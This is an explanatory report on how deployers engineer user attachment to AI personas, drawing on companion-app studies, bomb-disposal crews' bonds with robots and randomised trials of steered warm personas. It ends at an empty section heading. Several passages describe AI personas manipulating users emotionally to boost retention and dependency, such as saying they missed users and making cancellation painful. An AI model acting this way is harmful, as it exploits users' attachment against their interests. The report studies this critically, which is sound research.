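# Engineering user attachment to AI personas to serve deployer goals

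## Personas, deployers and attachment: the question explained

Engineering user attachment to an AI persona means giving an AI system a character that people grow attached to, because their attachment serves a goal of the deployer, the organisation that runs the system. The persona is the stable character that users meet, including its name, voice, manner, apparent feelings and often an apparent history. The best-known examples come from companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which mainly offer an ongoing friendship or romance with an AI persona. Other organisations also have reasons to encourage attachment. A hospital might want patients to warm to a health assistant, and an army might want crews to look after a robot.

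ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, provided the first evidence that people confide in machines even when they know what they are talking to. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, yet in the account that Berry and Ciston (2024) quote, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Fluent language models probably strengthen this tendency. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer, because the language they ordinarily encounter always expresses somebody's thoughts.

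Using AI for company is now fairly common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, taken at the start of a randomised trial, in which 33% said they had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support at least once during the previous twelve months. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% a product designed for companionship. The 33% includes anyone who sought comfort from a chatbot even once, so it measures exposure and is weak evidence of how many people have formed a bond. Young people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to seek such conversations. The figures are higher among American teenagers. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of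 1,060 of them, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. The paper also reports that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

### Model developer, deployer and user

These conversations involve three parties. The model developer trains the underlying language model, the deployer chooses a persona and offers the system to users, and the user talks to it. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. A small company that offers AI companions may instead rent its model from another company.

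OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Its term for the deployer is "developer", meaning the customer who builds a product on the model. Users typically see only their side of the conversation and the replies. They may not know that the deployer has given any instructions, and, in OpenAI's words, "their goals may not align with the developer's goals".

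Two of the document's examples show how a deployer's instructions can conflict with what a user wants. In one, a deployer instructs the model to act as a mathematics tutor who gives hints and withholds solutions, and the model should keep giving hints even when a pupil demands the full solution. In the other, a shop instructs its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products when they ask about a competitor. The tutor overrides the pupil's immediate wish to serve something the pupil presumably wants in the longer term, whereas the shop assistant overrides the customer's wish to benefit the shop. A conflict between deployer and user is therefore not objectionable in itself, and much depends on whose benefit explains it.

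A deployer goal is the behaviour that the deployer wants the persona to bring about, and the user may not know about it. It differs from what the user wants because the deployer chooses a persona for a whole population of users before meeting any of them, and judges the choice by quantities it can count, such as renewals, minutes of use or doses taken. The user comes to the persona after a bad day or with a question.

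OpenAI gives deployers wide latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market. This argument works best for products that users can switch without regret. A user attached to a particular persona can't get it from a rival, so competition restrains the deployer less.

### Building a persona

In pre-training, a developer trains a language model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Doing this well requires some representation of the people who wrote the text and the characters who appear in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the resulting model to an author who can write many characters. In post-training, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the model to make the replies the developer prefers more probable.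 On their account, post-training refines one of these characters, and users then talk mainly to that character. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

If Marks and colleagues are broadly right, training a model on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, including that person's other traits. This would explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. A developer who trains for warmth may likewise get other traits that go with it. Models can also display emotions that no one set out to train. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, express joy after finishing difficult debugging, and Marks and colleagues know of no part of the training that would directly encourage this. Anthropic acknowledges that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know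 who it is.

Likeability is nonetheless partly a design aim. According to *Open Character Training* (2025), leading AI companies use a form of post-training called character training to make the assistant more engaging and relatable, and to instil traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models on people's approval of short, isolated exchanges. Friendliness wins approval in such exchanges, so a persona can drift towards befriending its users even if nobody set that as a goal. They use the term "relationship-seeking behaviour" for simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

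Because personas can drift in this way, this report uses "engineered attachment" for attachment that a deployer, to serve its goals, either sets out to produce or knowingly lets a design produce. The definition applies, for example, when a company notices its users bonding with a charming trait it didn't plan and keeps the trait because renewals are up.

Most deployers create a persona by writing instructions rather than training a model. The model receives these instructions before the user's first message, and they can set the persona's name, past, tone and way of responding to a sad user. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), deployers can steer tone and even point of view within safety limits, and the system people use includes memory and other product features besides the model. Memory matters because a bond needs continuity. In *A Pragmatic View of AI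 Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a person can have a relationship with an agent that retains past interactions and adapts to them, in a way that a one-off exchange does not allow.

The way an app presents its character also builds the persona. Replika, one of five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined screen by screen, shows its character as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. The character also keeps a diary, which strengthens the illusion that it is active while the app is closed. Characters on Paradot, another of the five, have a job, a city, an age, a voice and a photo gallery. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes how a conversation of more than fifty exchanges on Nika AI triggers a journal entry in which the companion recounts the conversation and its supposed feelings about it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past,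 a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on such chatbots, warns designers that attentive replies, a stable personality and emotional expression can each intensify attachment.

Users also help build personas. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) distinguishes personas designed by a platform from those that users design for themselves by choosing a description, an image and a voice. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which analyses posts by Character.AI users, describes people who fill a 500-character limit with personality traits and then edit the replies until the character sounds right. Users who do this work help create their own attachment. This reduces the deployer's responsibility but does not remove it, because the deployer still decides which settings exist, what the character retains and what it says unprompted.

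### What counts as attachment

In psychology, attachment means something narrower than fondness. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adult partners, pets and objects. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of attachment and looks for each among users of companion apps.

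- **Proximity maintenance** is a lasting wish to stay close. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described daily sessions of minutes to hours, some of them at fixed times such as before bed. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users placed the assistant below all their human relationships.
- **Separation distress** is sadness, grief or longing when the other is gone. After Replika removed a feature for erotic roleplay, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and some described the loss of the companion's whole personality.
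- A **safe haven** is someone to turn to for comfort under stress. In the survey of American teenagers, 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.
- A **secure base** is a bond that gives a person enough security to explore and cope elsewhere. Some studies find that users of companion apps feel more connected to other people, but De Freitas regards the evidence for this marker as the most tentative of the four.

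The evidence for the four markers comes largely from separate studies of different people. It supports the claim that each marker occurs among users of AI companions, but it does not show how many users have all four.

Liking is the pleasure a conversation gives. People usually want more of what they like, but psychologists have found that they sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured liking and wanting separately, asking participants how likeable and engaging the AI was and how sad they felt when conversations ended. Trust is a belief that a system is competent or honest. It can exist without attachment, as when someone completely trusts a navigation app but would never miss it. People can also miss a companion whose advice they would never follow.

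Habit is harder to tell from attachment, since opening an app every night at eleven could reflect either. A survey that De Freitas describes offers one way to separate them. Replika users estimated how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost their companion, a favourite app, a brand, a car or a pet. Expected disappointment was not noticeably higher for the companion than for the other things. Expected mourning was higher for the companion than for any other technology, and only a pet scored higher. These are active users' predictions of their own feelings, and people often get such predictions wrong, but habit alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

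These distinctions determine which products raise the question. A pill reminder that works through routine, or through a patient's well-founded trust in a clinic, doesn't depend on attachment, even if it has a pleasant manner.

De Freitas also separates attachment from caregiving, the motive to protect and comfort someone who seems to need it. A persona that seems vulnerable can appeal to this motive as well as to the user's own need for comfort. This distinction matters when a deployer wants users to look after something.

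### What deployers want from it

Retention and spending are the best-documented deployer goals. De Freitas notes that consumer companion apps typically make their money from engagement. The five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined sell subscriptions and in-app currency. One of them, HiWaifu, which is built around anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement each time the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters to talk to when the user closes the chat.

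Another goal is to get users to disclose more about themselves. People tell a sympathetic listener more, and this information can improve the product, inform advertising or help a clinician. Replika asks new users to complete a long survey about their desires and mental health before the relationship has really begun.

Other deployers want users to do something away from the screen. For example, a health service wants patients to keep to their treatment, and an army or a factory wants its people to use a machine correctly, notice faults and maintain it. The deployer may earn nothing from an extra hour of conversation, while the user may benefit greatly if the persona works. Published research on attachment to AI personas has focused on companion apps, so its findings about retention don't automatically apply to these settings.

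### Three invented cases

Three invented cases, simpler than any real product, put the question in a form that one can argue about.

An army gives a bomb-disposal robot a name and a friendly voice. It wants crews to clean and charge the robot, report faults early and act on its warnings. The crews want this too, because a neglected robot may fail beside a live bomb. But the army bought the robot to take a person's place next to the bomb, and soldiers have formed bonds even with robots that had no such persona. Is it acceptable for the army to encourage affection for a machine that crews must be ready to lose?

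A health service offers patients a medication coach, an app that warmly asks after their grandchildren and sounds pleased when they report taking a pill. Both the patients and the health service want the treatment to succeed. But a patient may start taking the pills to avoid disappointing the coach, and may then find it awkward to admit that the side effects are unbearable. Is it acceptable to give patients a motive they did not choose if it helps bring about a result they want? The answer might be different if the manufacturer of the pills ran the coach.

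A company sells a monthly subscription to an affectionate AI companion. The persona tells users that it has missed them, and the company earns more the longer they stay subscribed. Users signed up for affection and may reasonably say they are getting what they pay for. But the same affection makes it painful to cancel. Is it acceptable for a company to deepen users' attachment when it profits from their finding it hard to leave?

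## What soldiers' attachment to robots shows

Real bomb-disposal crews have grown fond of robots that nobody had tried to make likeable, unlike the one the army plans in the invented case. For *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 members of the US military's explosive ordnance disposal teams, which find and disarm bombs. Their remote-controlled robots had cameras and a gripping arm for inspecting or disarming devices. The robots could not respond socially, and Carpenter concluded that no deliberately designed social cue had prompted the way crews treated them.

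### What the crews said

Carpenter recruited participants during 2011 through social media, emails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and near military bases. Snowball recruiting, in which participants lead the researcher to others, worked best. Her notices invited anyone with military experience of field robots, but she began with a volunteer from the local bomb-disposal community, and all 23 participants came from that field. The 22 men and one woman averaged 34 years of age and 13 years of service. Each filled in a questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, in a coffee shop or over Skype. Carpenter and a second researcher separately sorted the transcripts into themes.

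Interviews like these can show which feelings occur and how people explain them, but they are a poor guide to how common those feelings are. Participants who recruit one another may think alike, and an advertisement for a study of "human-robot teams" may attract people who have a story to tell about a robot.

Every participant defined a robot with a word such as tool, device or machine, but many described their own robot differently. An Army sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady (all the names are pseudonyms) had named his robot Elly. He coaxed her with "C'mon honey" while he took bombs apart, and thought of the team's robots as almost part of the family. Wade called his Fido, and a colleague named Edison called his Ed. Connor's team named every robot. Towards the end of their tour they were sleeping in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot locked in beside them, and the junior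 member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle. After an explosion destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots, choosing those of film stars and musicians.

The people who used the names knew they were partly a joke. Connor said the names kept morale up. Jed, a Navy team leader, had served on a younger team that named some of its robots and on an older one where the idea never came up. Carpenter concludes that a robot's design and tasks affected how lifelike it seemed, but so did loneliness, boredom, the character of the team and the time spent with that one robot. An army that wanted crews to see their robots as lifelike would control only some of these factors.

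Losing a robot brought mixed feelings. Jed was angry that somebody had blown up his robot, partly because he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He also felt a little melancholy about a robot that had "given its life", and glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not the crew. Ben, of the Air Force, described a sense of loss, but far less than he would feel for a wounded friend. After a bomb destroyed another technician's robot, a sign appeared at the base with the man's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Several participants dismissed the idea of attachment. Aaron said that any feelings his team had towards a robot were mostly anger and frustration, because the robots kept losing radio contact or spinning in circles.

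Some operators experienced the robot as part of themselves. David called it an extension of his hands. Simon, a Marine, said you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked, and Jed's ideal robot was a complete avatar of himself. Carpenter cites research suggesting that people extend themselves more readily into robots that look less human. If so, giving a robot its own voice and personality could make it feel less like part of the operator, even as it makes the robot feel more like a companion.

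Neither feeling is quite attachment as psychologists define it. The interviews contain clear signs of only one of De Freitas's four markers, separation distress, and even that mixes grief with annoyance at losing equipment. What many of the crews describe is closer to caregiving. Wade looked after Fido as well as he did his team members, keeping it clean and its batteries charged, because if something happened to the robot, he would have to approach the bomb himself. The hypothetical army wants a persona so that crews will clean and charge their robot, but crews who would have to take the robot's place already have a strong reason to do both.

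Carpenter reports that danger to the robot did not affect operators' decisions. They reasoned that the alternative was to risk a person. Rashad, an Army sergeant, said that crews use robots "because they're expendable". Brady, however, said "yes and no" when Carpenter asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions. He said that blowing up a robot was much better than blowing up a human being, but after four months with one robot he did not want to learn the quirks of another.

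The denial should be taken seriously because these were experienced people describing a choice they had faced repeatedly, and choosing a colleague's life over a machine is not difficult. But any competent bomb-disposal technician would give the same answer, whether or not it was true. Someone who hesitated for a few seconds before sending the robot forward might not have noticed, or might have attributed it to caution. Participants may also have cared how they came across. After reading his transcript, one team leader asked Carpenter to soften a remark that you "always" have problems with robots. Carpenter acknowledges that she learned less about decisions than about feelings. The interviews are good evidence that these operators would not knowingly sacrifice a life to save a robot, but weak evidence about whether attachment has smaller effects when the danger to people is less obvious.

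### Medals, funerals and a run under fire

Some accounts describe much stronger bonds. *How humans bond with robot colleagues* (Gorvett, 2018), a BBC Capital article, describes Boomer, a small robot that searched for bombs at Taji in Iraq. After an explosion destroyed it in 2013, soldiers reportedly held a funeral with a 21-gun salute and gave the robot a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star, medals meant for people. Robots of this type cost about $19,000 and were not particularly hard to replace. Gorvett also mentions that a manufacturer received a box of robot remains with a note that read "can you fix it?"

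In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) repeats two stories that have circulated since at least 2009. In one, a soldier with tears in his eyes asked a repair shop to put a robot called "Scooby-Doo" back together. In the other, a soldier ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot.

These stories are all anecdotes. Gorvett names neither a witness nor a unit, and Wood is repeating what someone else wrote. Even if the stories are true, the soldiers' motives are unclear. The funeral may have expressed grief, the kind of humour seen in the sign at Ben's base, or both. The soldier under fire may have been rescuing a friend or fetching equipment that his team needed the next morning. In 2015, Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* cited a study in which some soldiers insisted on getting the same robot back after a repair. Affection could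 explain this, but Brady's remark about quirks gives another possible reason. The run under fire is the most troubling story because, if affection was the motive, a soldier risked his life for a machine that was meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

However strong these bonds are, nobody engineered them, because the robots had no persona until crews gave them one. But an army could start to engineer attachment without changing the machine. If it learned how crews behave and began issuing robots with names already painted on, in the hope that crews would keep them cleaner, it would be using the attachment for its own goal. An army that added a voice and a personality would be building on a bond that may already be as strong as the army needs.

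### Personified robots in a simulation

Interviews don't settle whether fondness for a robot changes what people do. Mark Billinghurst, a professor of human-computer interaction, and researchers at the US Air Force Academy tested this in a simulation, and *Band of brothers and bolts* (Wen, Stewart et al., 2018) presents their preliminary results. Earlier experiments had measured empathy for a robot at the end of a trial, so they could not show whether the feeling was a passing reaction or altered behaviour. Wen and colleagues tracked what participants did over time and found that empathy for a robot companion could change people's actions enough to affect their ability to fulfil a mission.

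The University of South Australia (2019) later summarized the research. Two groups of teams carried out a range of simulated tasks, one with a personified robot and the other with a robot that was not personified. Teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to risk its destruction, and were more sensitive to its health and to the possibility of seeing it "killed". According to Billinghurst, people in these teams were also willing to take more personal risks. Participants who limited their use of robots, or did without them, achieved about as much overall as those who used them, by working harder themselves.

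The summary gives no sample size, margin of error or baseline. The 12% could therefore mean a fall from 50% to 44% or from 50% to 38%, and readers can't judge how easily chance could have produced it. The simulation could also exaggerate the effect, because sparing the robot puts nobody in real danger, or understate it, because people may care less about a simulated robot than about one they have slept beside for weeks.

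The result need not contradict what the bomb-disposal crews said, because they were asked about a choice between a robot and a human life. Participants in the simulation could instead shift a little work from the robot to themselves, task by task. Risk can move to people in this way even if nobody believes a machine is worth a life. Scientific American mentions similar behavior by Roomba owners who cleaned up before switching on the robot vacuum, to show appreciation for its hard work.

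People differ in how readily they react this way. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked people to strike a simple robotic object, and those high in empathic concern, a lasting tendency to feel for others, hesitated. A persona that an army issues to every crew would probably influence some soldiers much more than others.

A rough calculation shows how even a modest reluctance to risk the robot could defeat the army's purpose. Suppose a crew sends its robot to 100 suspected bombs, and it breaks down ten times, so a person has to finish those jobs on foot. The army then gives the robot a friendly persona. The crew maintains it so well that the breakdown rate halves, but on 12 of the next 100 jobs the crew spares the robot and sends a person. The robot breaks down on about four of the other 88 jobs, so a person now walks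 up to a bomb about 16 times instead of ten. Even if the robot never broke down, a person would still go 12 times.

These figures are invented, except for the 12, which is taken from the size of the simulated effect. A real crew might also wait or find another method. Under these assumptions, the persona would do more good than harm only if the crew spared the robot on about five jobs or fewer. Because the robot exists to take a person's place, a small reluctance to risk it can cancel a large gain in reliability.

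### The case for warm machines

Armies nonetheless have reasons to want some warmth between soldiers and machines. In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) argues that mixed teams of people and machines need the qualities human teams rely on, including trust, acceptance and social connection. A pilot flying alongside autonomous drones must quickly understand what they are about to do, and humanlike cues may help. In *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) use theories of social cognition to explain how attributing human traits to autonomous machines (anthropomorphism) could improve soldiers' communication with them.

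Distrust has drawbacks, since a crew that does not trust its robot may leave it in the truck. Mino, one of the Air Force technicians Carpenter interviewed, never had much confidence in his robot. His distrust was well founded, because its batteries died and it swerved into walls, and giving it a cheerful voice would not have fixed those faults.

Scientific American describes a US Air Force call for research, worth an estimated $7.5 million, on how to "harness the socio-emotional elements" of trust between people and "inject them into human-robot teams". A spokesman said the aim was "appropriate" trust, not simply more of it. A persona is poorly suited to that aim because it can raise trust whether or not the machine deserves it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians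 in a simulation, with advice from a robot. They trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike, although a humanlike appearance is no evidence that a robot can tell combatants from civilians.

People can trust a machine too much even when it has no persona. In 2003 a largely automated US Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members, and a week and a half later the same system killed an American pilot. The human supervisors had deferred to the machine's analysis. Soldiers in that position need a way to tell when the system is likely to be wrong. A voice that is always warm would not help them do this, but one that becomes less confident when the sensor data are poor might.

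The maintenance argument has a similar problem. In the simulation, teams with the personified robot were more sensitive to its health, which a maintenance officer would want, but they were also less willing to put it in danger. Concern for a machine's condition may persist even when soldiers need to risk it.

Soldiers who accept a robot as a teammate may take on obligations to it that the army does not want. Maurer, in *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?*, imagines J.O.E., an infantry robot that shares meals and dirty jokes with its squad but cannot suffer. Jeremy Bentham held that moral consideration depends on the capacity to suffer, and on that view soldiers would owe J.O.E. nothing. But soldiers learn never to leave a fallen comrade, and Maurer observes that this training stresses loyalty to the group over the qualities of the individual. The rule might therefore cover a robot that soldiers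 fully accepted as a comrade. Johnson adds that soldiers could come to see AI teammates as deserving more protection than human adversaries. That would endanger people outside the team, such as enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

These objections apply to machines that an army must be ready to lose. They are much weaker against, say, a virtual interviewer that asks service members about their health. For a bomb-disposal robot, a plain voice that reports faults early, gives clear warnings and expresses no wish to survive would probably give an army most of what it wants, though crews would no doubt still name the robot.

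### Soldiers as handlers

To keep the benefits of a close working bond while avoiding its drawbacks, Wood proposes that soldiers stop thinking of themselves as users of AI systems and become their handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog handler cannot see into the dog's mind but knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave, and soldiers need the same kind of knowledge about AI systems whose workings nobody fully understands. Handlers would take part while the system was still in training and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide when it was safe to use, and afterwards they would help technicians find faults. They would also be responsible for what it did, as a dog handler is responsible for deciding to take off the muzzle.

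Most of this depends on familiarity, which does not require a persona. Wood uses Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, the belief that something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A handler who has watched a system fail in training can have well-founded performance trust in it. A persona that professes concern for the crew invites moral trust as well. Wood finds it unclear how an AI system could be sincere, and thinks that soldiers who see its displays of sincerity as mere programming may trust it less. Johnson notes that people tend to feel less responsible for a task's outcome when the interface is humanlike, so a strong persona might also weaken the handler's sense of responsibility.

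One drawback of the comparison with dogs is that handlers love their dogs. Wood warns that soldiers who became that attached to their machines might value them above human safety, and wants training to stress that machines are replaceable. Johnson also recommends teaching soldiers about the risks of treating AI systems as human. Such training may achieve less than they hope, because the bomb-disposal crews already knew that their robots were replaceable tools and some of them still felt a sense of loss.

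Wood's other remedy is to pair the handler with an AI program, which engineers install in a robot shortly before it goes into the field. If a bomb destroys the robot, the program survives. This might work well for a bond that forms through conversation. It fits the crews in Carpenter's study less well, because they had bonded with physical machines and valued, among other things, knowing how loose or tight one machine's controls were. The remedy also shifts the attachment to the program. A crew that readily sacrifices robot bodies may still object when the army replaces the program with a better one, much as Replika users grieved when the company changed their companions.

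Wood wants handlers to understand that AI systems are not agents, at least for now, but also to view them as collaborating partners, because treating an unpredictable system like a hammer is risky. These views are in tension, though soldiers may well manage both. Jed called his robot a tool and a "poor little fella" almost in the same breath. But he and his colleagues came to that mix of views on their own, with a good deal of joking, and said they could set the affection aside when a life was at stake. If an army designed a system to seem like a partner, it would be encouraging soldiers, who cannot freely refuse the equipment it issues, to act on a belief that the army does not hold.

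## What trials show about warm personas, attachment and compliance

Randomised trials can show what a designed persona adds, which the interviews with bomb-disposal crews can't, because those crews bonded with robots that had no designed persona. If a trial randomly assigns people to a warm or a cold persona, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a sizeable difference that later appears between them probably comes from the persona. The most informative trials so far are those that Kirk and colleagues ran in the UK between April and June 2025. They varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour one language model displayed and tracked the people who talked to it.

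### Warmth as a dose

Most deployers set a persona with written instructions, which are too imprecise for a good experiment. "Be fairly friendly" doesn't specify an exact level of friendliness, and a user can undo it by asking for a more businesslike tone. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of those layers to push the replies in a chosen direction.

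To find a vector for relationship-seeking, the team assembled about 16,000 pairs of alternative replies, one inviting a bond and the other keeping its distance. An optimisation procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable. Steering replaces h, the model's numbers at the chosen layer, with h + λv, where v is the vector and λ (lambda) sets how strongly it is added or subtracted. At 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it is at its warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trials used five variants of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

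In a calibration study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and stayed about as coherent. The team also simulated users who tried to change the persona mid-conversation, for example by asking it to talk like a close friend. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model, at one and a half times the trials' maximum strength, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. So commercial personas that rely on instructions are probably less stable than the ones in these trials, and their users have more influence over how warm they become.

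In the main trial, researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five variants, about 400 people per variant, to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two trials, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are less reliable than comparisons among the five variants.

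### A month with a warm or a cold model

The table gives the main results from the four-week trial. Each figure is the average score for the two warm variants (λ above 0) minus the average for the two cold ones (λ below 0), in points on a 100-point scale.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
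| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Most of these effects are modest, and a deployer who warmed up an ordinary assistant would probably gain less, because the researchers' baseline was a model they had made colder than normal. Still, ten minutes a day with a research chatbot is a weaker stimulus than an app with a face, a diary and a pet name for its user.

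Participants enjoyed the warm variants more than the cold ones but did not find them more useful. Their ratings of helpfulness stayed stable all month, while the warm variants' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm variants and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold variants' formality. A deployer who compared two personas in a single afternoon would overestimate the warm one's lasting advantage almost threefold.

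Warmth had no discernible benefit for wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores, emotional health and social health. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health, where the interval also included zero. Intervals this narrow largely rule out even a small average effect. People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, straight after talking to a warm variant, but this improvement also faded over the month.

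Both the warm and cold groups talked to an AI, so this result concerns warmth and does not show that talking to an AI is useless. De Freitas reviews experiments in which a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up. In another experiment he cites, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did.

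After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity for improvement than a direct harm, but this inference depends on a non-randomised comparison between trials.

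### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately and found that the two moved in opposite directions with the warm variants. The conversations became less engaging, but users felt increasingly sad when they ended, and this sadness grew faster at higher doses.

This pattern isn't necessarily a bad sign, since old friends are also less exciting than new ones and people would miss them more. Kirk and colleagues reply that people also feel better understood as a friendship matures, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was steeper with the warm variants. Their reply is partly convincing, although participants still felt better understood by the warm variants than by the cold ones.

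Sadness rose for every variant, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. It rose more with warmer variants, but the difference only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.045). The trial therefore gives strong evidence that a warm persona produces more attachment than a cold one, but weaker evidence that attachment keeps growing as the pleasure fades. If attachment does keep growing, this will matter for consent, because people sign up while using the model is still pleasant.

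The team also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over time. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues read as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this last pattern for every 23 who get a warm variant instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. "Dependency" is a strong word for it, because a participant could qualify through two slight trends in opposite directions without having neglected anything or suffered. Still, if the 1-in-23 ratio held for an app with a million users, over 40,000 more people would show the pattern with a warm persona than with a cold one.

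The researchers tested behaviour as well as self-reports. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye, and they had reported far more sadness about the conversations ending than the others had (66 points against 36). However, the warm and cold groups did not differ on average in how often they said goodbye. Goodbyes were most frequent at λ = +0.5, but they were also fairly common at −1, where about 16% of those who said goodbye came away feeling more negative about the AI. The only behavioural measure therefore supports the effect of warmth less clearly than the questionnaires do.

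### Why moderate warmth has the most effect

In this trial, engagement, attachment, friendship and the wish for future AI companionship all rose as the persona became warmer, peaked at λ = +0.5, and fell at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may not accept a machine that gushes or claims to have had a childhood. The trial tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could lie anywhere in the region of +0.5.

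Appeal and attachment peaked at the same dose, so a responsible deployer could not get the most appealing persona by stopping at a dose too low to create attachment. A company that tested several personas and kept the most popular would end up with the one people find hardest to part with, even if no one there intended it.

Ordinary assistants may already be close to that point. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model scored about the same as their own model at λ = 0.28, which is slightly closer to the peak than to the unsteered model. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* fits this finding. It followed 149 people for five weeks, encouraged 89 of them to use tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini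 for social and emotional conversation, and found that perceived attachment increased.

Participants who used a warm variant for a month were more inclined, by about five points, to think that AI systems really are conscious, though most still thought they are not. This effect kept rising with the dose instead of peaking at a middle dose, and it did not appear after a single session.

Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable or engaging participants found the model, and its effects on other measures were mostly null. This is surprising, because there is a good argument that a bond needs continuity, and participants did notice whether the model remembered them. Part of the explanation may be that people mistake warmth for memory. Among participants whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm variant were more likely to think that it did.

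People in these trials knew they were talking to an AI, which may limit how close they get. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026) found that an AI created more closeness than human partners only when the researchers labelled it as human. An honest deployer would not have that advantage, but the UK trials show that some attachment forms even when people know they are talking to an AI.

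### Time spent with a chatbot

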